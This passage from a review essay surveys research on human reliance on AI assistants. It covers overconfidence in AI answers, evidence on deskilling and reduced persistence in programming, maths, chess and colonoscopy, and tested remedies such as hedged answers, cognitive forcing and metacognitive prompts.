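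Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, so that doubtful answers expressed doubt, both gaps became smaller.

Missing information was therefore one reason users had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's probabilities helped show which answers were doubtful, but its normal explanations didn't convey this well. Artificial Analysis found that current assistants differ greatly in how often they answer "I don't know", so the size of the gap today probably depends on which assistant a person uses.

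### Why confidence rises

One possible reason is that people treat fluent text as a sign of truth. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how a fast, fluent answer could remove the feeling of difficulty that would normally prompt a person to stop and check.

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues partly tests this. Some participants had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a message stating which answer was correct, with no argument. On the final question, 42% of people changed their answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after the message. Well-written arguments are persuasive, but even the message alone reduced people's confidence in their original answer by about 20 points.

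The text also helped people tell true answers from false ones. In the first four conversations, when people got no feedback, they adopted the adviser's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. After bare messages, true answers had no such advantage. If people responded only to fluency, they should have accepted fluent false arguments as readily as fluent true ones. To test the effect of fluency properly, researchers would have to compare a fluent and a clumsy version of the same argument.

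Another explanation is that people copy the AI's confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues showed people an AI's confidence alongside its advice, and people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards it. This change could persist after the AI stopped giving advice, and was smaller when people were told immediately whether each decision was right. Steyvers and colleagues' finding about wording is consistent with this explanation.

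Users copying the AI's confidence could also explain the film experiments, where the AI stated false details without hedging, including the model year of a car. But neither Marcoccia and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave varied how confident the AI sounded, so their results can't confirm this explanation. Copying can also help users. If the AI sounds less confident when it is wrong, a user who copies its confidence will have better resolution than she could achieve alone.

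People may also mistake knowledge they can look up for their own. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, found that people who had just looked up explanations on the internet thought they could explain unrelated things better too.

The same thing doesn't seem to have happened with ChatGPT in Fernandes and colleagues' study. Before the test, participants thought they could solve 11.64 of the 20 problems without AI, and afterwards 11.61. Their estimate for ChatGPT alone rose from 16.5 to 17.7. They credited ChatGPT, perhaps because they had to paste or type every problem into it, which made it hard to forget where the answers came from. The event-planning experiments described earlier also gave only weak evidence that advice raises self-confidence. People could still mistake an AI's ability for their own over months of use, or when its suggestions are mixed in with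 their own writing.

People's general confidence in AI is enough to explain most of these results. They expect AI to be right most of the time, and they have roughly the same confidence in the answers it gives them. Before the law school test, participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 83% of the problems, and afterwards they thought they had solved about 83% with its help. In the film experiments, average confidence was about 75%, although nearly all the answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues found that people already relied heavily on the language model in the first conversation, before they had seen how accurate it was, and became more sceptical only when feedback showed them its mistakes.

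General trust would also explain why resolution is poor. If a user relies on one overall opinion of an AI, she will be about equally confident in all its answers. When the AI improves, that opinion may become accurate without any effort from her, but she still can't use it to identify which answers are wrong.

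## Does relying on AI weaken people's skills, and do they notice?

People usually need some skill of their own to find the errors in an AI's answers, and relying on AI may weaken that skill. People can lose a skill they had (deskilling) or, as beginners, fail to acquire one. They may also give up sooner when working without AI, even on problems they could solve.

All of this distorts the choice between working alone and using AI. A programmer who doesn't notice that her skill has declined will overrate both her own ability and her chances of spotting a mistake in the AI's fix. A beginner who has always worked with AI has little evidence of what she can do alone. Someone who gives up after a minute never finds out whether ten minutes would have been enough, so she may underrate herself and hand too much over to AI.

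Lost skill is also hard to see while the AI is available. Suppose an AI gets 70% of tasks right, and the person checking its work catches half of its errors and gets 60% of tasks right when she does them herself. By the earlier formula, the two together get 79% right. If her skill declines until she catches only a quarter of the errors and gets 40% of tasks right herself, her unaided performance has fallen by 20 points, but the joint result falls only to 73%.

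### Learning a programming library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes them as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web, and a random half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

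Those who had used AI did clearly worse on the quiz. The paper reports a gap of 17%, although its figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. The AI users were not clearly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing prompts. But the time limit hides part of the benefit, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

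The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. This makes sense, because the typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical person with AI. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so people had to learn how it works before they could continue. Finding faults is also the skill a programmer most needs for checking what an AI has written.

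Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six styles:

| What they did | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
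| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows scored 33% on average, and the 12 in the last three scored 69%. The overall gap implies that people without AI scored about two thirds. Those who used AI to understand the code therefore learned roughly as much as they would have without it. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to what people learned.

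The groups are very small, and people chose how they used the AI. Those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers, or more curious about Trio. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code were the slowest group and had the worst scores. Asking for fixes may teach people little, or people who were already lost may have had to ask more often.

### Practising maths at school

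Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a guided version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers, and some without AI. All of them then took an exam without AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, summarises the results, which look like this if the grades of students without AI count as 100:

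| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Guided tutor | 227 | no clear difference |

Students with the plain chatbot did much better in practice but worse in the exam, so they apparently used it to get answers they would otherwise have had to work out. The guided tutor avoided most or all of that harm. But it more than doubled practice grades without clearly improving exam grades, so even with a well-designed tutor, practice grades were a very poor guide to what students had learned.

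### A trial in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay about it. Half, chosen at random, could use AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. A week later they took a longer, unannounced test, again without help.

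Students without access to AI scored 56.3% on the first test, and access raised scores by 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations. Only about 70% of the students with access used AI, so the gain for those who did was larger, at around ten points.

Some of this gain was probably not learning, because students with access to AI broke the rules more often during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for 17% to 22% of the difference. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, when the AI group was 3.9 points ahead, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The October version of the paper also reports slightly higher marks for the group's unaided essays, but the July version reported little change in essay quality, so the essays are weaker evidence than the tests.

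### Why the trials disagree

People in these trials used AI in different ways. At Middlebury, 61% of AI users turned to it only for help, mostly by asking for explanations. Another 27% also had it do some of the writing, and 9% only had it write for them. In the Trio experiment, half of the AI users relied on it heavily to write or repair code.

The mix of styles of AI use could account for the whole loss in the Trio experiment. By a rough calculation, if only one in ten participants had relied heavily on AI, and each style had still led to the same scores, AI users would have averaged about 66%, roughly the same as people without AI. But the mix doesn't explain why AI users at Middlebury did better than the others.

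The calculation assumes that the style caused the scores. Some evidence for this comes from experiments that randomly chose which learners to steer towards more active use of the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the rest. The Middlebury students had to remember facts and mechanisms, and an AI that answers questions can make those easier to grasp. They also spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. The Trio participants already had instructions with examples, so they needed explanations less, and with AI they ran into fewer of the errors that would have taught them to debug. The incentives differed too. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and gave them a lottery ticket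 for each correct test answer, while Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked participants to work quickly.

The Middlebury students also spent about the same time studying with AI as without it, because they had little else to do in the lab. At home, students can stop when their homework is done. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) studied AI's effects on homework and exams using data on 26,000 secondary-school students in China who started using AI at different times. According to The Decoder, six months after students first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Fortune (2026) reports that the losses came largely from students who had AI complete their homework quickly and accurately. Contractor and Reyes add that AI users did as well in exams as other students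 if they spent as long on their homework.

Both results can be true. In the Middlebury trial, one session raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations without AI, and AI added another 0.28, so students with AI learned about 27% more in the same time. If the Chinese students had also learned 27% more per minute but studied for only 45 minutes instead of 64, they would have learned about 10% less in total. This assumes that learning is proportional to time, which is only roughly true.

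The Chinese study was observational. It relied on students' own reports of when they first used AI, and those who started early may have been losing interest in school anyway. But Fan reports a similar split in records from an adaptive-learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and their results fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones.

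In 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes compare with their own, access to AI tools raised unaided scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. Learning with AI therefore does not always leave people worse off, but many of those tools were designed for teaching, so we can infer little from the average about students who use an ordinary chatbot to finish their homework.

### Years of practice with AI

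Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, so they can't show what happens to people who practise with AI for years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) studied 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice problems and compete for a rating.

Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed more of these signs improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, which is 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. Among recent entrants to the main university contest, those whose practice had shifted more towards this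 pattern even tended to be in higher-scoring teams.

Yao suggests that most users with these traces let AI replace practice, while those who qualified for elite contests used it to practise better. That would fit the Trio results, but the evidence is indirect. A programmer who thinks longer before submitting, or who picks easier problems, could leave similar traces without using AI. The timing of the shift towards this pattern also didn't closely match the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

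Chess players have trained with strong computers for much longer than programmers have had AI coding assistants. Yao cites a 2023 study in which this training raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so players still have to find their own moves, whereas a coding assistant can do the work that a programmer would otherwise practise on.

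### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people on whether AI makes people less persistent. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 beside the problems. It had been given the solutions in advance, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer.

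These are the results for the last three problems, which everyone did alone:

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test taken without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also became small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that people solve fewer problems after using AI is fairly good, but the evidence that they give up more is weaker and rests mainly on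 the first and third experiments.

Giving up can't explain the whole drop in solved problems either. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, that would account for only about half of the drop in each experiment. The rest came from people trying and getting the answer wrong. The obvious explanation is that people who had used AI had less practice, since those without it had just worked through 11 or 12 similar problems themselves.

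In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints, 89% for those who said they had not used the AI, and 77% for the group that never had it. Those who said they had not used the AI had the same practice as the group that never had it, so they were probably better or more motivated, even though the groups had looked similar in the test at the start. The same may be true of some people who asked for hints, which could explain part of their lead over those who asked for answers and means their score doesn't show that asking for hints is harmless.

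Liu and colleagues suggest that an AI that answers in seconds changes how long people think a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't learn what they are capable of. Either change would lead people to use AI even more, but the experiments didn't test these explanations. Participants also had nothing to gain by persisting, and some may simply have been annoyed at losing the AI. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

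### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 specialists at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations without it in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after, though the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

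The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but these differences don't explain the fall, which if anything is slightly larger after adjusting for them. Still, the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have changed between autumn and winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and other changes in the mix of patients, and found no other direct evidence of deskilling of this kind. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, although these were rare in both periods.

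If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for it to mark something and searched less carefully when it was off, rather than lost the ability to recognise adenomas. They had been practising for almost 28 years on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Searching less carefully would harm patients as much as a loss of skill would, but the habit would be easier to reverse.

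A longer study found no decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes how Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and more than 4,700 examinations. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better at finding them without it, and weaker doctors did not change. This study was also observational, and its team included developers of the AI system. With one study finding a decline and one finding none, it remains unclear whether AI reduces doctors' ability to find adenomas.

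There is some evidence that office workers learn from using AI instead. Yao cites a study in which call-centre workers with an AI assistant still handled chats faster when it broke down than they had before they got it. He also cites a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026). In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. AI may have helped some of them learn, while others relied on it instead of learning.

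### Do people notice?

In some experiments, people who used AI were fairly aware that they had learned less. Shen and Tamkin's participants without AI rated their own learning higher than those with AI did, and they had in fact learned more. One AI user admitted to feeling lazy, and another still saw "a lot of gaps" in their understanding. The students described earlier, who built a web page with a coding agent, also knew that they understood their programs less well.

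But Shen and Tamkin asked after the quiz, when people had just found out what they didn't know. Contractor and Reyes asked students to rate their knowledge before the first test. Students with AI rated themselves at about 4.7 out of 10 and those without it at about 4.8, but the students with AI then scored 7 points higher, so they had learned more without noticing.

After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked the same students how much AI had changed their scores, or would have changed them. Students who had not had AI thought it would have added 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured gain of 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use it estimated 3.0 points on average, which is close to the measured gain, although most individual estimates could still have been wrong. Both groups thought they had got under 40% of the questions right when they had got about 51%, another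 case of underconfidence.

These results suggest that people judge their learning better after trying to use it without help. That would fit the finding from simple perception tasks that confidence is more accurate after an attempt than before one. But nobody has directly compared judgments made before and after an attempt for learning with AI, and the trials differ in many other ways.

Other studies found that people overrate what they learn with AI. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI in the Turkish maths trial, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning* describes a study at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea in which 88 students used GPT-4o at different stages of studying. Among those who used it to solve problems, students who usually depended heavily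 on AI scored lower on the test. Yet the heavily dependent students felt they had learned more and were more satisfied.

The Korean result is suggestive but weak, because the researchers assigned the stage at which students used AI, not how much they depended on it. Weaker students may rely on AI more, and people who like AI may both use it a lot and think well of what they learn from it. On average, students who used AI to solve problems scored higher than those who used it only to understand the concepts, so the study is not evidence that solving problems with AI prevents learning.

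Surveys of workers can't settle whether relying on AI weakens people's skills or whether they notice. In a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, people reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI, but these reports concern effort rather than skill. A worker can correctly notice that writing a report has become easier without knowing whether she could still write one alone. To learn whether people judge their own skills accurately, the researchers would have had to ask them how well they could do a task without AI and then test them. The endoscopy studies compared records of what doctors found, not doctors' opinions of their own skill, so they don't show whether doctors notice a change.

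### Why ease feels like learning

Psychologists distinguish how well people perform during practice from what they can still do later. The two can move in opposite directions, and practice that feels harder often produces longer-lasting learning. Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call difficulties that have this effect "desirable difficulties". Examples include recalling something instead of rereading it, and finding and correcting one's own mistakes.

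Someone practising a skill can't observe how much she will remember next month, so if she is getting answers right quickly now, it is natural to think she is learning. This is a useful but imperfect clue when she works alone, because she produced the answers herself. When she uses AI, she may be getting answers right because the AI can do the problems.

Reading a solution can mislead a student about her own ability, just as reading finished code can mislead a programmer. If the AI explains that 5/6 − 1/3 is 5/6 − 2/6, or 1/2, every step is obviously right. But the AI chose the common denominator for her, and in the next problem she will have to find it herself.

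A fluent answer may remove the feeling of difficulty that makes people stop and check. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Yizhou Fan, Luzhen Tang and colleagues (2024) suggest that learners who rely heavily on AI may therefore develop what they call "metacognitive laziness", a habit of avoiding deliberate mental effort, including monitoring their own work.

In one study, 117 university students revised an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or writing tools, or with no extra help. The ChatGPT group's essays improved the most, but the students in that group did not clearly learn more about the subject or get better at applying what they knew. They also did less to monitor their own work, according to records of their on-screen activity.

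Those results fit the idea of metacognitive laziness but don't establish it. With about 29 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss in knowledge. Motivation also didn't differ between the groups, so "laziness" may be the wrong word. Even a student who wants a better essay has less reason to keep checking her own draft when a tool can improve it.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured how much results obtained with AI can mislead. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. In the middle part of the experiment, some participants could give up a small part of their score to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the position of one object. In the last part, everyone worked alone again.

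Wu and colleagues then used people's results in the middle part to predict their results in the last. For those who had asked for help, the prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute, or about 6% of what they actually achieved. For those who hadn't, it was slightly too low. People would make the same overestimate if they judged their skill by their recent results with AI, but the study did not ask participants to predict their own results.

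The puzzles provide less clear evidence that AI weakened anyone's skill. People with cheap access to AI improved less than those without access, but the difference was small enough that it could easily be due to chance. In the last part, the people with cheap access placed objects as accurately as the others but took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle. How long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help mattered more than how often they asked.

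People who judge their skill by their results can badly overestimate it when a chatbot gives them complete answers, but only slightly when they get an occasional small hint, because the work is still mostly their own. Any Turkish student who used the plain chatbot and judged her progress by her practice grades would probably have thought she was well ahead when she was falling behind.

### Is it rational to let some skills go?

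People have always given up skills when a tool made them unnecessary, and practising a skill they hardly need is a waste of time. This argument gets stronger as AI improves. If the programmer from the start of this section had an AI that got 95% of tasks right instead of 70%, she and the AI together would get 96.5% right with her full skill and 95.5% with her reduced skill, a loss of one percentage point instead of six. If errors are easy to fix, avoiding that loss may not be worth several hours of practice a month.

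The argument assumes, first of all, that the AI will be there. For the doctors in Poland it was on for only some of the examinations. Randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that AI raises detection by about 8.1 points while it is on. If its introduction really lowers detection by 6 points while it is off, patients as a whole gain only if it is on for more than about 43% of examinations:

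$$8.1\,s > 6.0\,(1 - s) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s > 0.43$$

where $s$ is the share of examinations with AI. A clinic that always uses it would come out ahead, and one that uses it one day in five would do harm. (The trials may also overstate what AI adds, if the doctors in them had already become less careful without it.)

Letting a skill go is also risky when mistakes are serious and only someone with that skill would notice them. Losing one point in a hundred is minor if the result is a clumsy sentence, but not if it is a wrong dose of a drug. Yao adds that AI is weakest on the hardest problems in a field, which is where experts are most needed. If each person sensibly gives up a skill because others still have it, eventually too few people may be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

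Some skills are also worth having because other skills depend on them. Hardly any adult needs to subtract fractions by hand, but as Liu and colleagues point out, a child who can't do it will struggle with algebra. So a calculator could do a lot of harm to someone still learning fractions, even though it does little to someone who already understands them. The same is probably true of AI and programming. An experienced programmer who stops writing routine code still knows what good code looks like, and could probably get back into practice fairly quickly. A beginner who has never written any lacks that knowledge and is poorly placed to judge whether she will need it.

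Giving up a skill is reasonable only if the person knows she is doing it. A driver who knows she can no longer find her way without satellite navigation will charge her phone before a long trip, but one who wrongly believes she still knows the roads won't, and will get lost if the battery dies.

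## What helps people judge better when to use AI?

Researchers have tried to correct several of the mistakes described so far by showing people how well they do without AI, attaching warnings to doubtful AI answers, and making people think before they see the AI's answer. Most of these remedies make people more cautious without necessarily improving their judgement. Colombatto and colleagues note that some just move people from over-reliance to under-reliance.

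Suppose a remedy raises people's accuracy by $g$ points on questions the AI gets wrong, and lowers it by $l$ points on questions the AI gets right. If the AI is right on a share $p$ of the questions, overall accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,l$$

Suppose a remedy leads people to reject 20 percentage points more of the AI's wrong answers ($g = 20$) and 5 points more of its right ones ($l = 5$). People then gain 7.5 points if the AI is right half the time, but lose 2.5 points if it is right 90% of the time. A remedy helps regardless of the AI's accuracy only if people reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones ($l \le 0$).

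### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, had people guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. In their first experiment, 94 people had help from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 cases. Those with worse calibrated self-confidence showed more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). But people who are bad at the task could easily be both poorly calibrated and poor at judging when to rely on the AI, without one causing the other.

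In the second experiment, 241 people worked without AI, and the researchers compared three ways of improving their calibration with no treatment:

| Method | What people did | Calibration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Explained why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence | Better | More effort and a more complicated task |
| Bet | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer | No clear change | Needs something to stake |
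| Feedback | First did 20 practice cases, saw the right answers and compared their confidence with their accuracy | Better | Extra time, and cases with known answers |

Betting didn't work, perhaps because ten coins were worth only five cents. The groups that bet, thought of the opposite or received feedback all answered more accurately than the untreated group. The untreated group's confidence was the worst calibrated, yet its members were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than people who had thought of the opposite or received feedback.

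The third experiment tested feedback with 117 people who then worked with the AI. Those who received feedback under-relied on the AI less, but their over-reliance did not clearly change. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer given with more confidence. They were right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's answer, slightly more often than the AI (75%).

This result is weaker evidence of better reliance than it seems. Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as under-reliance if the AI had been right, so getting better at the task would by itself make people appear to rely on the AI better. The feedback group had just practised on 20 cases and been shown the answers. The two groups did not clearly differ on a stricter measure, accuracy in cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. To separate the effect of practice from the effect of confidence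 feedback, researchers would have to give a third group the same practice and answers but no information about their confidence.

Siding with the more confident party also has a drawback. When the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right, people who had received feedback made more errors than those who had not. More accurate self-confidence therefore helps people choose between their own answer and the AI's only if the AI's confidence is also accurate.

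### Warnings that an answer may be wrong

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes/no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the questions. For some of these people, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

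People who saw AI answers without hedges answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. Personal hedges raised this to 72.8% and impersonal ones to 67.9%, though the second increase could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. These are the shares of questions people answered correctly:

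| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal hedges | 92% | 89% | 44% | 52% |
| Impersonal hedges | 95% | 83% | 33% | 48% |

By the formula above, a random personal hedge improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For a random impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 57%. These thresholds are very rough, but they show why the result may not carry over to a better AI.

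Hedges would be much more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right and people react to impersonal hedges as they did in this experiment. If the AI hedged half of its answers at random, people would get about three fewer questions right than with no hedges. If it hedged only the 20 wrong answers, they would get about three more right. The gain is small because people who are warned that an answer is doubtful still have to find the right one.

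Personal hedges may also have made people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people who had seen personal hedges elsewhere were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw any. But they were also less inclined to use the system again (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3).

The exact wording an AI uses to express confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published figures are multiples of 4%, so each phrase probably had only about 25 ratings. A company could therefore change how much people rely on its assistant by changing the phrase it uses most often, without making it any more accurate.

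The confidence an AI expresses in its wording needs to match its real chance of being right. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) designs and evaluates factuality indicators for chatbots. Such indicators also need to reflect the AI's real chance of being right. Some current assistants already give a useful warning by declining to answer when they don't know.

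Telling people accurately how likely an AI is to be right doesn't always improve their decisions. In the first experiment by Ma and colleagues, showing people the AI's well-calibrated confidence reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and did not clearly improve their accuracy. Even when an answer has only a 60% chance of being right, a person should reject it only if she can do better than 60% herself.

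Explanations might help people judge when to use AI. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, cites a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues in which people delegated better when explanations made clear how their own reasoning differed from the model's.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors use checklists and compulsory pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too quickly. Psychologists call these methods cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with AI advice. In the first, people answered on their own and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

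The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. The table gives the results for that first step:

| | AI's answer shown at once | With cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
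| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think (cognitive forcing) made them much better at catching the AI's errors, raising their accuracy when the AI was wrong by 19 points, but it barely changed their overall accuracy. The averages imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%. With these effects, cognitive forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 79% of the time. Because the averages are rounded, the true threshold could be several points higher or lower.

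The three versions did not clearly differ, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. It also doesn't show how experts would respond, since the participants were ordinary people recruited online.

People found the forced versions more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people tended to do best when the AI was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses a design by user ratings could therefore easily reject the one that helps people catch the most errors.

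Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking hard (a trait called need for cognition). When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got the whole task right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For people low in the trait, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, which makes it less certain that forcing helps people high in the trait more. They also liked the forced versions less.

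When people use generative AI for a long task, such as writing a report, doing it themselves first can take more work than the AI saves. Sketching part of an answer first might keep some of the benefit, although this experiment didn't test that. Someone planning a dinner party could list the main steps before reading the AI's plan, and a programmer could write two or three tests before reading the AI's code. The maths tutor that gave Turkish students hints instead of answers was based on a similar idea.

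People may avoid systems that force them to think, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. This could also reduce the losses when the AI is right. But designers would need to recognise those decisions, which again requires judging when to rely on AI. In practice, they could use the stakes as a guide instead, because people usually know how much harm an error would do even if they can't tell how likely it is.

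In Shaw and Nave's experiment, paying people for accuracy and giving them immediate feedback led them to follow fewer of the AI's wrong answers and more of its right ones.

### Prompts to plan and reflect

In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch and colleagues propose that AI tools should prompt users to plan their work and evaluate themselves. For example, a tool could ask a user what a good result would contain before she writes her request, and then, before she accepts the answer, ask whether she could spot a mistake in it.

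In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) tested such prompts on 40 students. The students had 25 minutes to research how AI affects education, using the AI search tool Perplexity. A researcher watched half of them work and sent them questions such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?"

Students given prompts searched for 4.9 topics on average, compared with 2.6 for those without, and 80% pursued an idea through follow-up questions, compared with 50%. Six of the 20 students without prompts stopped within ten minutes, but only one of those with prompts did. However, some students who were already confident in their knowledge or their way of searching got little from the prompts, so prompts may do least for the overconfident. When asked to summarise what they had learned, one student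 asked Perplexity for a summary.

Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCues*, automated the prompts and tested them on 146 people. Participants researched either whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to allow music in school exams. The prompts made people more confident in their opinions. They also led people researching music to search more widely, but had no clear effect on how widely people searched about social media. Participants clicked on fewer than three sources on average, with or without prompts.

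Neither question has an agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. Users may have become more confident because the system praised them for good habits, with messages such as "Great job engaging with the sources!" Praise can raise people's confidence whether or not their judgement has improved. The earlier student experiment didn't measure accuracy either, so both experiments are evidence that prompts change how people search, but not that they help people decide when to trust AI.

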